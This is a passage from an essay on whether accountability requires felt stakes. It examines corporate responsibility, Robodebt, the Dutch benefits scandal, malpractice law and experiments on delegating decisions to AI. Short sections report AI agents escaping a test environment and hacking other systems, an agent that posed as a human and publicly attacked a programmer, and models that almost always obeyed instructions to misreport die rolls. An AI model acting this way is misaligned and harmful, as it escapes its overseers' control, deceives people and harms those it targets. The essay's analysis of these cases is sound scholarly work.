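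If institutional accountability is enough, it must be enough even when one person is obviously to blame. Suppose the radiologist did leave the file unopened. The hospital explains this to the patient without naming her, pays him in full, and changes its software so that nobody can sign a report on an unopened scan. A court publishes a ruling against the hospital. Together, these steps serve every purpose in the table, yet most people would say that the patient still has a complaint against the radiologist.

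, yet most people would say that he still has a complaint against her.

Gogoshin could reply that the patient either wants other patients to be safe, which they now are, or wants her to suffer, which is a wish he should resist. But the patient may instead want her to admit that she owed him a look at his scan. Kiener would side with the patient, since she contributed to the harm, had a duty to guard against it and, as the inquiry found, was at fault. Kiener's system of answering might be enough, but only because it requires people like her to answer as well as the hospital.

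The two claims also lead hospitals to behave differently. A hospital that accepts only the first has to look for someone at fault before it can say that nobody was. One that accepts the second has much less reason to look, so after a few years its records will seem to show that nobody was ever at fault.

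## Do institutions themselves have anything at stake?

The hospital can record every tumour it misses, but it has no feelings about any of them. If an agent has to feel its losses to be accountable, the hospital isn't accountable for missing the patient's cancer, and no company or government has ever been accountable for anything. Yet people blame companies and governments every day, and this doesn't seem as confused as blaming a scanner. Anyone who says AI systems can't be accountable because they can't suffer therefore has to either deny that companies and governments can be accountable or accept that something without feelings can be. If they accept that, an AI system's lack of feelings doesn't settle whether it can be accountable.

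Amy Sepinwall of the Wharton School thinks companies can't be blameworthy. According to the summary in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation*, she argues that we can only blame those who can feel guilt, and companies have no feelings. She doesn't mean to excuse corporate wrongdoing. The law professor Albert Alschuler, quoted by the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), thought blaming a corporation "no more sensible than attributing blame to a dagger".

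Shoemaker (2019) argues in *Blameworthy but Unblamable* that companies can do blameworthy things but lack the capacities that make someone a suitable target of angry blame. He thinks this paradox goes away once we accept that there is more than one kind of responsibility.

The dagger comparison leaves out the important fact that a company, unlike a dagger, can make decisions. A company that sells a car it knows to be dangerous could have decided not to.

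### Companies as agents

Peter French argued in 1979 that companies are full moral persons because they have internal decision structures. These include an organisation chart, which sets out who may decide what, and rules for recognising when a decision is the company's own. If a hospital's purchasing manager buys a scan reader because the board approved it under these rules, the hospital intended the purchase, but if she buys it because her brother sells it, only she did. According to teaching notes from Youngstown State University, French needed this account because he thought a company could be accountable only if it performed intentional acts that weren't simply the acts of particular people inside it.

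In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit argues that companies are conversable agents, which roughly means that others can reason with them and hold them to their word. He argues that such agents are fit to bear responsibility for what they do. Pettit and Christian List have also explained why a group's opinion can differ from that of most of its members. Suppose three hospital directors agree to buy the scan reader only if it is accurate enough and their staff can check its work.

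| Director | Is it accurate enough? | Can staff check it? | Should we buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three directors oppose buying the software. But the board voted on each of the two conditions for buying it, and a majority found that the software meets each one, so to act on its findings the board has to buy. When a patient later asks why the hospital bought the software, an honest answer will give reasoning that most of the directors rejected.

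This is a good argument that a company can make decisions of its own. It doesn't show that the company has anything to lose, and Pettit and List don't think it needs to. List's conditions for responsibility, which he also applies to AI systems, are about judgment, information and control. If these are the right conditions, accountability doesn't require felt stakes, and an AI system that met the conditions would be accountable too.

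Someone could still accept the argument for hospitals and reject it for software. Véliz holds that understanding harm takes some experience of it. A hospital could get that understanding from its directors and staff, who have felt pain and know what it is like to fear an illness, but software has no such people to draw on. In that case, though, much of what makes the hospital accountable comes from the people in it, and it matters what happens to them when something goes wrong.

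### Can a company be guilty without feeling it?

Björnsson and Hess (2017) argue in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* that a company can do everything a guilty person does. On their account, a guilty person believes she did wrong because she didn't care enough about others. She keeps her attention on the wrong, puts up with people's anger, accepts losses to make amends and changes her ways. She does at least some of this because she did wrong, not to look good.

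Their example is Acme, a chemical manufacturer that aims to make a profit and protect the environment. A competitor publishes evidence that Acme's new production line has polluted a river. Acme investigates, and its board votes to accept that the company is responsible. It reprimands the managers who designed the line, gives money to environmental causes and starts an expensive clean-up. Workers also become more careful with chemicals without anyone telling them to, and the habit lasts. All of this could happen even if nobody at Acme felt guilty or believed that Acme had caused the pollution.

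Many people will object that guilt has to hurt. Björnsson and Hess reply that the pain of guilt matters because it is disruptive and unwanted, and that Acme's situation is too, because its new concern for the river conflicts with its old routines and it has to change them to get rid of the conflict. They think this disruption can satisfy people's anger as well as pain can. That seems optimistic, because a company also goes through unwanted disruption when it replaces its payroll system, and people who live by the river may not see much difference between the two kinds of disruption.

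Björnsson and Hess have a better answer to the suspicion that Acme is only protecting its image. Human beings may also have learned to apologise because it benefits them, and their apologies can still be sincere. Outsiders can roughly check Acme's sincerity by seeing whether it keeps paying for the clean-up after newspapers stop covering it. But Björnsson and Hess are describing what companies could do, and they also cite the legal scholar Joel Bakan, who argued that many existing companies fit the profile of a psychopath.

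By the same reasoning, some machines would count as moral agents. An AI that runs a company could record a fault as its own, pay the victim more than the court ordered, and change its priorities in ways that reduce the company's profits. Anyone who thinks that would only imitate guilt should probably say the same of Acme. Björnsson and Hess accept that some readers will see their conclusion as a reason to reject this whole approach to moral agency.

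### Who pays the fine?

A more down-to-earth answer to the dilemma is that companies have something at stake because people do. If a court fines the hospital, somebody will regret it. *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981) explains why that somebody is often the wrong person. The title comes from Lord Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor of England, who thought it pointless to look for a conscience in something with "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked".

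When a company is fined, its shareholders lose first, because their shares fall in value. Some of them profited from the offence, but others may have bought their shares later from people who kept the profit. Lenders then hold riskier debt. If the fine is large enough, the company may dismiss workers who had nothing to do with the offence, or raise its prices, so that the customers it cheated help pay the fine. A public hospital has no shareholders, and a big fine would leave it with less money for radiologists.

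Coffee thinks judges impose small fines partly because they foresee this. In the best-known American price-fixing case of the 1950s, makers of electrical equipment paid an average of $16,550 each. General Electric paid the most, $437,500, about 0.1 per cent of its profit.

A fine large enough to deter an offence can be more than the company is able to pay. Suppose a company can gain $1 million from an offence and has an 8 per cent chance of getting caught. Only a fine of more than $12.5 million would make the offence unprofitable on average, and a company worth $10 million can't pay that. The chance of getting caught is often low because the victims don't know what happened to them, as with most people whose scans a hospital has misread.

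A fine that should deter a company may not deter its managers. Coffee imagines an offence with a 40 per cent chance of detection, which is too risky for the company. But a middle manager may have a 50 per cent chance of losing his job if he obeys the law and misses his profit target. Head office sets the target and leaves the method to him. Coffee thought the most shocking safety violations nearly always came from decisions at this level, while senior executives could avoid hearing the details. The head of a radiology department with a waiting list to clear could be in a similar position.

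Coffee's solution was to prosecute the company and the individuals together, which also gives each a reason to provide evidence against the other. He also proposed an "equity fine", in which the company hands over new shares instead of cash. This makes existing shares worth less but leaves the company with the money to pay its workers. Coffee (2021) still defended the idea forty years later, writing that "deterrence requires that someone feel the penalty" and observing that cash fines seemed mostly to raise share prices.

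Coffee had shareholders in mind and hoped that big investors would pressure managers. If the aim is moral accountability, the person who feels the penalty must be someone who could have prevented the harm.

### The nearest human

AI systems make that person harder to find. One company may have trained the model behind the scan reader, and another may have adapted it using chest scans on which a contractor's staff had marked tumours by hand. The hospital may then have bought the scan reader through a supplier, and the radiologist signed the report. Each of them can blame somebody else's part of the work.

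Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, argues that the responsibility gap is just this old problem of many hands, unless the AI system is a responsible agent. In that case, he argues, we should think of it as a responsible collective, much as French and Pettit think of a company. He accepts that AI adds some new things to be responsible for, such as enormous databases and the criteria used in training. His argument helps explain the gap, but the contractor is still just as hard to question.

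When many people contribute to a harm, the blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and Elish argues that a person with little control over an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

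In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. American accident investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety management. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, but Uber had put one person in charge of watching a car that drove itself nearly all the time, and it could have known that people are bad at that kind of job.

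A reviewer can also be too rushed to examine what they sign. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes a system at the American health insurer Cigna that reportedly let company doctors reject claims in batches, after an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate a doctor could reject 3,000 claims an hour. The essay explains that this happens because a system can make more decisions at very little extra cost, but a person needs time to examine each one. It suggests asking who would review the additional decisions if an organisation used its system a hundred times as much.

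These doctors are not quite crumple zones. Someone who signs 3,000 rejections an hour must know he isn't reading them, and patients can reasonably blame him for signing. A radiologist who looks at every scan as carefully as forty seconds allow is in a different position, especially if she has asked for more time.

### What 27 experts said

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that some ways of building and using AI make accountability impossible, however hard people try. They analysed 15 papers and 27 interviews they had conducted for a broader project on AI accountability. Thirteen interviewees had technical jobs such as AI engineering, seven were legal experts, and seven worked on the combination of technology and society. They sorted 248 interview passages into nine categories and divided these into 20 themes.

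| Category | What gets in the way of accountability | Interview passages |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory gap | The rules are unclear, or people don't know them | 58 |
| Actor network dynamics | Too many people and firms are involved, or one is too powerful | 55 |
| Accountability displacement | People shift blame to others or to the AI | 33 |
| Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain a decision or trace its cause | 26 |
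| Sanction incapacity | Nobody can penalise the AI | 21 |
| Economic-driven prioritization | Speed and profit come first | 20 |
| Temporal rationalization | The system acts or changes too fast for its overseers | 19 |
| Moral incapacity | The AI can't understand or learn from punishment | 12 |
| Ideological rationalization | People talk as if nobody could control AI | 4 |

The numbers reflect how much material the researchers had for each category, not how common each problem is. Still, the interviewees said far more about unclear rules and long supply chains than about what machines can't feel. Twenty interview passages described people who had little or no contact with ethical or professional standards for AI, a theme that didn't appear in the papers. Only three interview passages and three from the papers were about someone who is formally responsible but has no authority to intervene.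 The study therefore provides little evidence of how common the rushed radiologist's position is.

Nguyen and colleagues also use "impossible" in a weaker sense than usual. They mean that no effort will succeed while the arrangement stays the same, and they accept that changing it may make accountability possible. The hospital would change the arrangement if it gave its radiologists ten minutes a scan and let them overrule the software. Nguyen and colleagues make a bolder claim that machines will never be able to learn from punishment. The study didn't test any machines, so this claim rests on other writers' arguments and the interviewees' opinions.

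They applied their list of 20 themes to OpenClaw and found 17 of them. OpenClaw is the open-source software behind an agent that published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. The agent presented itself online as a human coding specialist, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it, so the programmer could not find anyone to answer for the attack.

### Officials who can refuse

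Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that government departments need people who have discretion and something to lose. Instructions can't cover every case, so officials have to interpret them. Officials also have different moral outlooks, so someone is more likely to question a bad order or go to the press. A department can still control its officials because they care about their time, rank and income.

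On this account, the department needs people who respond to penalties. Schmitz and Bryson point out that people do so partly because they can suffer, though they don't think the department needs that suffering for its own sake. They call an arrangement in which responsibility disappears an "ethics sink". In their view, AI doesn't make such sinks unavoidable, and whoever designed one is at fault. They want a human to be accountable for each decision, and officials who work with an AI system to be able to check that it is working properly.

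However, Schmitz and Bryson also explain that officials traditionally accept a bargain in which they carry out orders as if they agreed with them and, in return, take little or no blame for the results. An official with a good career to protect may therefore be safest doing as she is told.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments. It used simple arithmetic, much cruder than today's AI. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, the system would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. The government would then claim that she owed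 it money, and she would have to prove that she didn't.

Australia's Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme. About 381,000 of them had paid about A$751 million, which the government agreed to refund. It also agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. A Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek's *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, the government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle.

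So there was an explanation, a public judgment, compensation and correction. Taxpayers paid for the compensation, including many of the people the government had wrongly pursued.

Holding individuals to account took much longer. In 2023 the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* identifies them as five officials and the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began. The NACC at first declined to investigate because it thought significant new evidence was unlikely, according to The New Daily's *Anti-corruption watchdog won’t pursue robodebt referrals* (2024). The NACC reconsidered after its inspector criticised how it had handled a conflict of interest, and opened an investigation in April 2025.

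In its report of 11 March 2026, the NACC (2026) found that two of the six, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared Morrison and the other three of corruption. The NACC found that Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services (Information Age, *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout*), had intentionally misled officials in another department who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. In 2017, it found, Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government.

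Neither will face prosecution as a result of the report. According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, there wasn't enough admissible evidence to prove an offence, and a criminal court couldn't use key admissions that the NACC had obtained. Bovens defines accountability as a single process that includes both the account and the consequences, but here the NACC got people to explain themselves and some of what they said couldn't be used to punish them.

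Being publicly named as corrupt is still a consequence. Andrew Wilkie (2026), an independent member of parliament, called the corruption finding "a rare moment of accountability", but thought many people would struggle to reconcile the lack of criminal referrals with the harm.

In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached its code of conduct 97 times over Robodebt. Those still in the public service received penalties such as reprimands, fines and demotions, but the commission couldn't discipline those who had left. Kathryn Campbell, who had run the Department of Human Services, resigned from a later defence job in 2023 after the government suspended her without pay. The governing coalition had lost the 2022 election, but it is impossible to say how much Robodebt contributed.

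### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For more than a decade the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them pay back their childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to pick out risky applications, which gave higher risk scores to parents who weren't Dutch citizens. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications, but Amnesty International found in 2021 that the official received no information about why the model had chosen them.

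The model caused only part of the harm. The authority also interpreted the law so strictly that a parent could lose a whole year's benefits over a missing document or a small unpaid bill. The country's highest administrative court accepted that interpretation until 2019. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Each was entitled to at least €30,000, or more than €1.2 billion in total.

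More politicians lost office in the Netherlands than in Australia. Menno Snel, the junior finance minister, resigned in December 2019. After a parliamentary inquiry reported "unprecedented injustice", the whole cabinet resigned in January 2021. Eric Wiebes, who had held Snel's job earlier, left the government at once, and Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, gave up the leadership of the Labour Party. But the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and led the next government.

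Legal penalties had much less effect. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. Both are parts of the Dutch state, so the fine mostly moved public money from one budget to another. Prosecutors had decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation, partly because the tax authority had immunity when carrying out government tasks.

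Both bureaucracies had the kind of people Schmitz and Bryson hope for. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the Dutch tax authority, wrote a memo in 2017 saying that it had treated parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside. In Australia, a compliance officer named Colleen Taylor told her superiors that the debts were wrong, but the department carried on. Both women had the judgment to see the problem and could have lost their jobs for raising it, but neither had the power to stop the scheme.

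The Dutch resignations come closest to showing how an institution can have a real stake in its decisions. A fine that a government pays to itself may have little effect, but ministers care about losing their jobs. By convention they answer to parliament for what their departments do, even if they didn't make the decision. This can be unfair to a minister, but it gives someone with power a reason to read a memo like Palmen's.

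### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Private companies have no equivalent convention. Farrar reports that agents got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI had to answer for those agents, and it disclosed what they had done.

By mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI how it tests and contains its models, according to a Euronews report summarised by The Next Web. It had put the same questions to Anthropic, which had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other systems. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate both companies, possibly starting that month.

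The European Union's AI Act allows the Commission to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such a fine would cost OpenAI's investors money, but not necessarily the people who decided how to contain the agents. Some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research covers tests like this one, so there may be no fine.

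## Does having something at stake make decisions better?

Fining OpenAI makes sense as deterrence only if people decide more carefully when they stand to lose something. Psychologists and economists have tested this idea for decades. They have found that people sometimes do take more care, but also that many respond to a threat by protecting themselves, which may not help the people the decision affects.

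### Expecting to explain yourself

In a typical experiment on accountability, psychologists ask people to judge something, such as how guilty a defendant seems, and tell some of them that they will have to justify their answer afterwards. Those people risk only slight embarrassment. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research and found that accountability could weaken a bias, strengthen it or make no difference.

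Whether having to answer for a decision improves it depends largely on what people know about their audience, and when they learn they must answer to it. If a radiologist knows that her head of department wants the waiting list cleared, the easiest way to please him is to clear scans. If she doesn't know what he wants, she has to work out what he might object to, and she may notice a weakness in her reading. If she learns only after signing the report that he will ask about it, she will probably look for reasons why she was right.

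Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people are most self-critical when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to someone whose views they don't know. It also helps if that person is well informed, has a good reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and about how people reached their opinion. Few workplaces meet these conditions. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects" on judgment.

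The prospect of a medical tribunal may make a radiologist more careful while she is reading a scan, but by the time of the hearing she has already made her decision and has a reason to defend it.

A later review is more optimistic. In *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (2019), Marija Aleksovska and colleagues reviewed 266 experiments and found that accountability had many good effects on individual decisions, though they warn that laboratory results don't always apply to public offices. The most common effect was that people took longer to decide. Taking longer doesn't necessarily mean deciding better, and Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) found no effect on accuracy in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*.

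Studies of people at work also have mixed results. Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, describes an experiment in which professional regulators judged a case from conflicting information. When they were held accountable, they spent longer on the case, remembered the facts more accurately, and didn't give too much weight to whatever they had read last. But *Do the Right Thing*, a study of a simulated meeting at advertising agencies, found that accountability sometimes led staff to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over accurate information.

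### Judged on the method or on the result

A hospital could judge its radiologist by how she reads scans or by how many cancers she misses. Psychologists call the first process accountability and the second outcome accountability, and most of them used to prefer the first. They had found that people who answer only for results tend to put more money into failing projects and think less carefully. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes an experiment by Marko Pitesa and Stefan Thau with simulated investments. Participants who had to justify the result they expected took more risks that would probably enrich themselves and cost their clients money than participants who had to explain how they had decided.

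Most of these experiments lasted a single session. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) used a ten-month forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The 1,850 participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. The researchers told some participants that only accuracy counted, some that only the quality of their reasoning counted, and others that both counted equally.

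The table gives the Brier score, a measure of accuracy, for each group's averaged forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers "50 per cent" to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. A forecaster who gives a 75 per cent chance to something that then happens scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.41 |
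| Their reasoning | 0.33 |
| Reasoning and accuracy | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 0.28 |

Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their reasoning by about a quarter of a standard deviation (0.23), and better than those who weren't held accountable by about half of one (0.49). The second difference is less reliable because Chang and colleagues recruited the forecasters who weren't held accountable separately and gave them no feedback. The others may have done better because they learned how their earlier forecasts had turned out. Forecasters held accountable for their reasoning, however, wrote explanations that helped other people more.

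*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) pooled nine experiments with 1,080 participants and found no overall difference in performance between judging people by their results and judging them by their method. Judging by results worked better for complicated tasks, by about half a standard deviation, and judging by method worked better for simple ones, by nearly one standard deviation. Results still varied widely within each group of tasks. The review also gives the same group sizes, 207 and 215, for two different experiments, which looks like a copying error. Its findings weakly support the sensible idea of making people follow the right method where one is known and checking their results where none is.

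Results are useful only if there are enough of them. The forecasters got about three a month. If radiologists each miss a visible cancer once every two years on average, about 39 in 100 of them will miss at least one in any given year, even if that error rate is ordinary. Among radiologists who miss twice as many, about 37 in 100 will miss none that year. A hospital that judged them all by a year's results would punish many of the better radiologists and pass many of the worse ones. The developer's software reads so many scans that an increase in missed cancers from 100 a year to 200 would be obvious, provided somebody counted them.

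### Patients who can't sue

Doctors have more to lose than forecasters do. Patients have sued about 31 per cent of American physicians at some point, according to figures cited in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026). Insurance usually covers the damages, but a doctor who is sued still faces months of stress, lost time and a damaged reputation.

The effect of the threat of lawsuits on medical care is hard to measure because nearly all patients can sue. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found an exception in the American military. Active-duty personnel could not sue over careless treatment by military doctors on a base, but they could sue if they were treated at a civilian hospital. Their families could sue in either place.

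Base hospitals might differ from civilian ones in ways other than the ban on suing, so Frakes and Gruber compared soldiers with their families. If care on base differs from care off base by more for soldiers than for their families, the extra difference probably comes from the ban. They also studied the closure of several base hospitals, which moved many soldiers from doctors they couldn't sue to doctors they could.

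The study looked at hospital inpatients, using records that covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. With both methods, patients who couldn't sue received about 5 per cent less care, measured by spending. They also had 22 per cent less diagnostic testing, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary by NBER, the research organisation that first published the study. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients in outcomes such as deaths and readmissions.

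Economists call it defensive medicine when doctors order care to protect themselves from lawsuits. Suppose a follow-up scan costs $500 and finds a dangerous illness in one patient out of 10,000. Scanning everyone would cost $5 million for each illness found. The doctor pays none of that, but she is the one a patient would sue if she skipped the scan and missed the illness.

Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive". Military doctors are more likely than other doctors to be salaried, and soldiers are healthier than most patients. Fear of lawsuits doesn't always lead to more treatment. In *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, the same two economists found that military doctors who were safe from lawsuits performed more caesareans. One possible reason is that a doctor who fears a lawsuit avoids some procedures because they might go wrong.

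The wider evidence gives little reason to think that lawsuits improve care. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies. Twenty examined deaths outside obstetrics, of which 15 found no link between deaths and doctors' risk of being sued, and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable admissions found a link.

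*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial in the same journal, warned that combining such different kinds of study may have hidden real effects. It also pointed out that doctors know little about the law and don't respond much to differences in their actual risk. If so, a state that makes lawsuits easier may not change what doctors do, because they already feared lawsuits and haven't noticed the new law.

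On the other side, Zabinski and Black (2022) found in *The deterrent effect of tort law* that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after American states capped the damages patients can get for pain and suffering. They compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with states that didn't, according to Public Citizen's *The relationship between medical-malpractice caps, patient safety, and tort law's ability*, which prints an earlier summary of the work. Courtemanche and Garuccio include this result in their review of more than 100 findings, but still conclude that caps generally reduce the amount of care without making patients worse off. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members would benefit from caps, supported their research.

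The legal standard doctors must meet may matter more than how much they can lose. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality?*, studied states that changed the standard courts use to decide whether a doctor was careless. Care seemed to improve when the standard rose, and Courtemanche and Garuccio add that this happened where care had been poor. Frakes and Jena found no sign that care got worse when states capped damages. A doctor can meet a higher standard by treating patients better, but a larger possible payout only gives her more reason to be careful, with no guidance on what to change.

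### Taking the blame away

Aviation has gone further and rewards people for admitting mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain for the same reason. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached the TWA crew.

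Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others, removing their names before it shares their reports. NASA runs the system, rather than the Federal Aviation Administration, because pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but this protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

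People send in tens of thousands of reports a year, so the promise clearly encourages them to speak up. The evidence that it saves lives is much weaker. Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but over that time airlines also installed alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, bought more reliable engines and trained crews to challenge their captains. Nobody has compared similar airlines with and without confidential reporting. The number of reports can't show how common a mistake is either, because reporting is voluntary.

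Pilots also have their own lives at stake, so they still have a strong reason to be careful without the fine. A radiologist's life isn't at risk when she misses a tumour, so a hospital that copied the aviation scheme would remove a larger share of what she has to lose.

New Zealand has come closer to trying this in medicine. In 1974 it replaced most lawsuits over personal injury with compensation from a public fund. Until 2005 patients usually had to show that someone had made an error or that they had suffered a rare and severe complication, but now they only have to show that treatment injured them. One hope was that doctors would be more open about what went wrong if they didn't fear being sued.

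There is little good evidence on whether removing lawsuits made New Zealand's hospitals safer. Researchers who examined the country's hospital records from 1998 linked about 13 per cent of admissions to an injury from medical care. A similar study in two London hospitals, whose patients could sue, found about 11 per cent. The hospitals differed in too many ways for this small gap to mean much. New Zealand's doctors also still face complaints and can lose their licences, so removing lawsuits left much of the blame in place.

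Defenders of the sufficiency view can fairly use these schemes to show that people will explain a mistake, and institutions will pay for it, without anyone being punished. But the schemes don't show that people learn more when no one is punished. In the military study, which is the best test of removing lawsuits, patients who couldn't sue did about as well as those who could, not better.

### Getting a machine to cheat

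Someone who hands a decision to an AI system may keep all the profit and feel less shame. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with die rolls in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten rolls on a screen and reported each one, earning one cent for a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. The true rolls were worth 35 cents, and someone who reported ten sixes would get 60 cents.

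In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or got a simple program to do it. Of those who used the program, some wrote a rule for each number on the die, some picked one of three sets of examples for the program to learn from, and some set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
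| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing rules for the program | about 75% |
| By choosing examples | about 50% |
| By setting the dial | about 15% |

In a second study, 801 people chose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were almost the same as in the first. Everyone could earn the same amount, and nobody faced a penalty for lying. The conditions differed mainly in how openly people had to ask for a lie. Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats, and that a vague instruction makes it easier to cheat without seeing themselves that way. If they are right, a felt stake was keeping people honest, and the dial weakened it.

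The figure for the dial probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time. However, the main results held when the researchers looked at the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

The researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, for a human assistant and for an AI model. People didn't ask the model to cheat significantly more often than the human. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, the difference was significant but small, with people asking models to declare 83 per cent of their income on average and human assistants 85 per cent.

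When told to cheat as much as possible, human assistants obeyed only about 25 to 40 per cent of the time across the two games, although refusing cost them money. The models obeyed more often: in the die game, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 did so 79 per cent of the time. In the tax game, the models obeyed about 60 per cent of the time. All four models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

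The researchers found a fairly good way to stop the models from misreporting the rolls without giving them anything to lose. They added a sentence to the end of the instructions that forbade misreporting. So even if the people refused because they would have felt bad, and the models obeyed because they had nothing to lose, the models didn't need a stake to stop.

Delegating a decision can make people behave better or worse. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, people played a game in which a group could lose its money unless its members put enough into a common pot. Those who delegated to artificial agents were more cooperative than those who didn't. The same paper describes an older experiment in which people who could choose a human agent to share out money for them tended to pick one who would give little away.

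### The doctor who disagrees with the software

A radiologist who works with AI still signs the report, so she still has something at stake, but the software changes which decisions put her at risk. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a hypothetical radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he doesn't recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer.

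Lang and colleagues use the case to ask who is to blame and offer no data on what doctors do. In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults about a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan. For the brain bleed, about 56 per cent sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and about 73 per cent did when an AI system had flagged the bleed. For lung cancer, the figure rose from about 65 to 79 per cent.

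The study surveyed the public rather than radiologists, but a radiologist who knew about it would have a reason to act on every warning the software gave, even if most were false. That would be defensive medicine again, with the software's warnings determining which tests are ordered. Fear of a lawsuit might have led the radiologist in Lang and colleagues' example to order a biopsy, which might have saved the patient. The same fear would also send many healthy people for biopsies they didn't need.

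The threat of a loss changes what people do, but they mostly change the behavior that gets punished. If a hospital punishes radiologists only for missed cancers, they will ask for more tests. If it punishes them for overruling the software, they will stop overruling it, even when they are right. A hospital that wants careful reading has to check how they read, for example by having a colleague reread a random sample of scans before anybody knows which patients are ill.

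### What studies of people can't show about machines

None of these experiments separates felt, functional and formative stakes. If a doctor becomes more careful, the study can't show whether that is because she dreads a lawsuit, could lose work or has learned from an earlier case. We therefore can't use the results to predict how an AI agent with money to lose but no feelings would behave.

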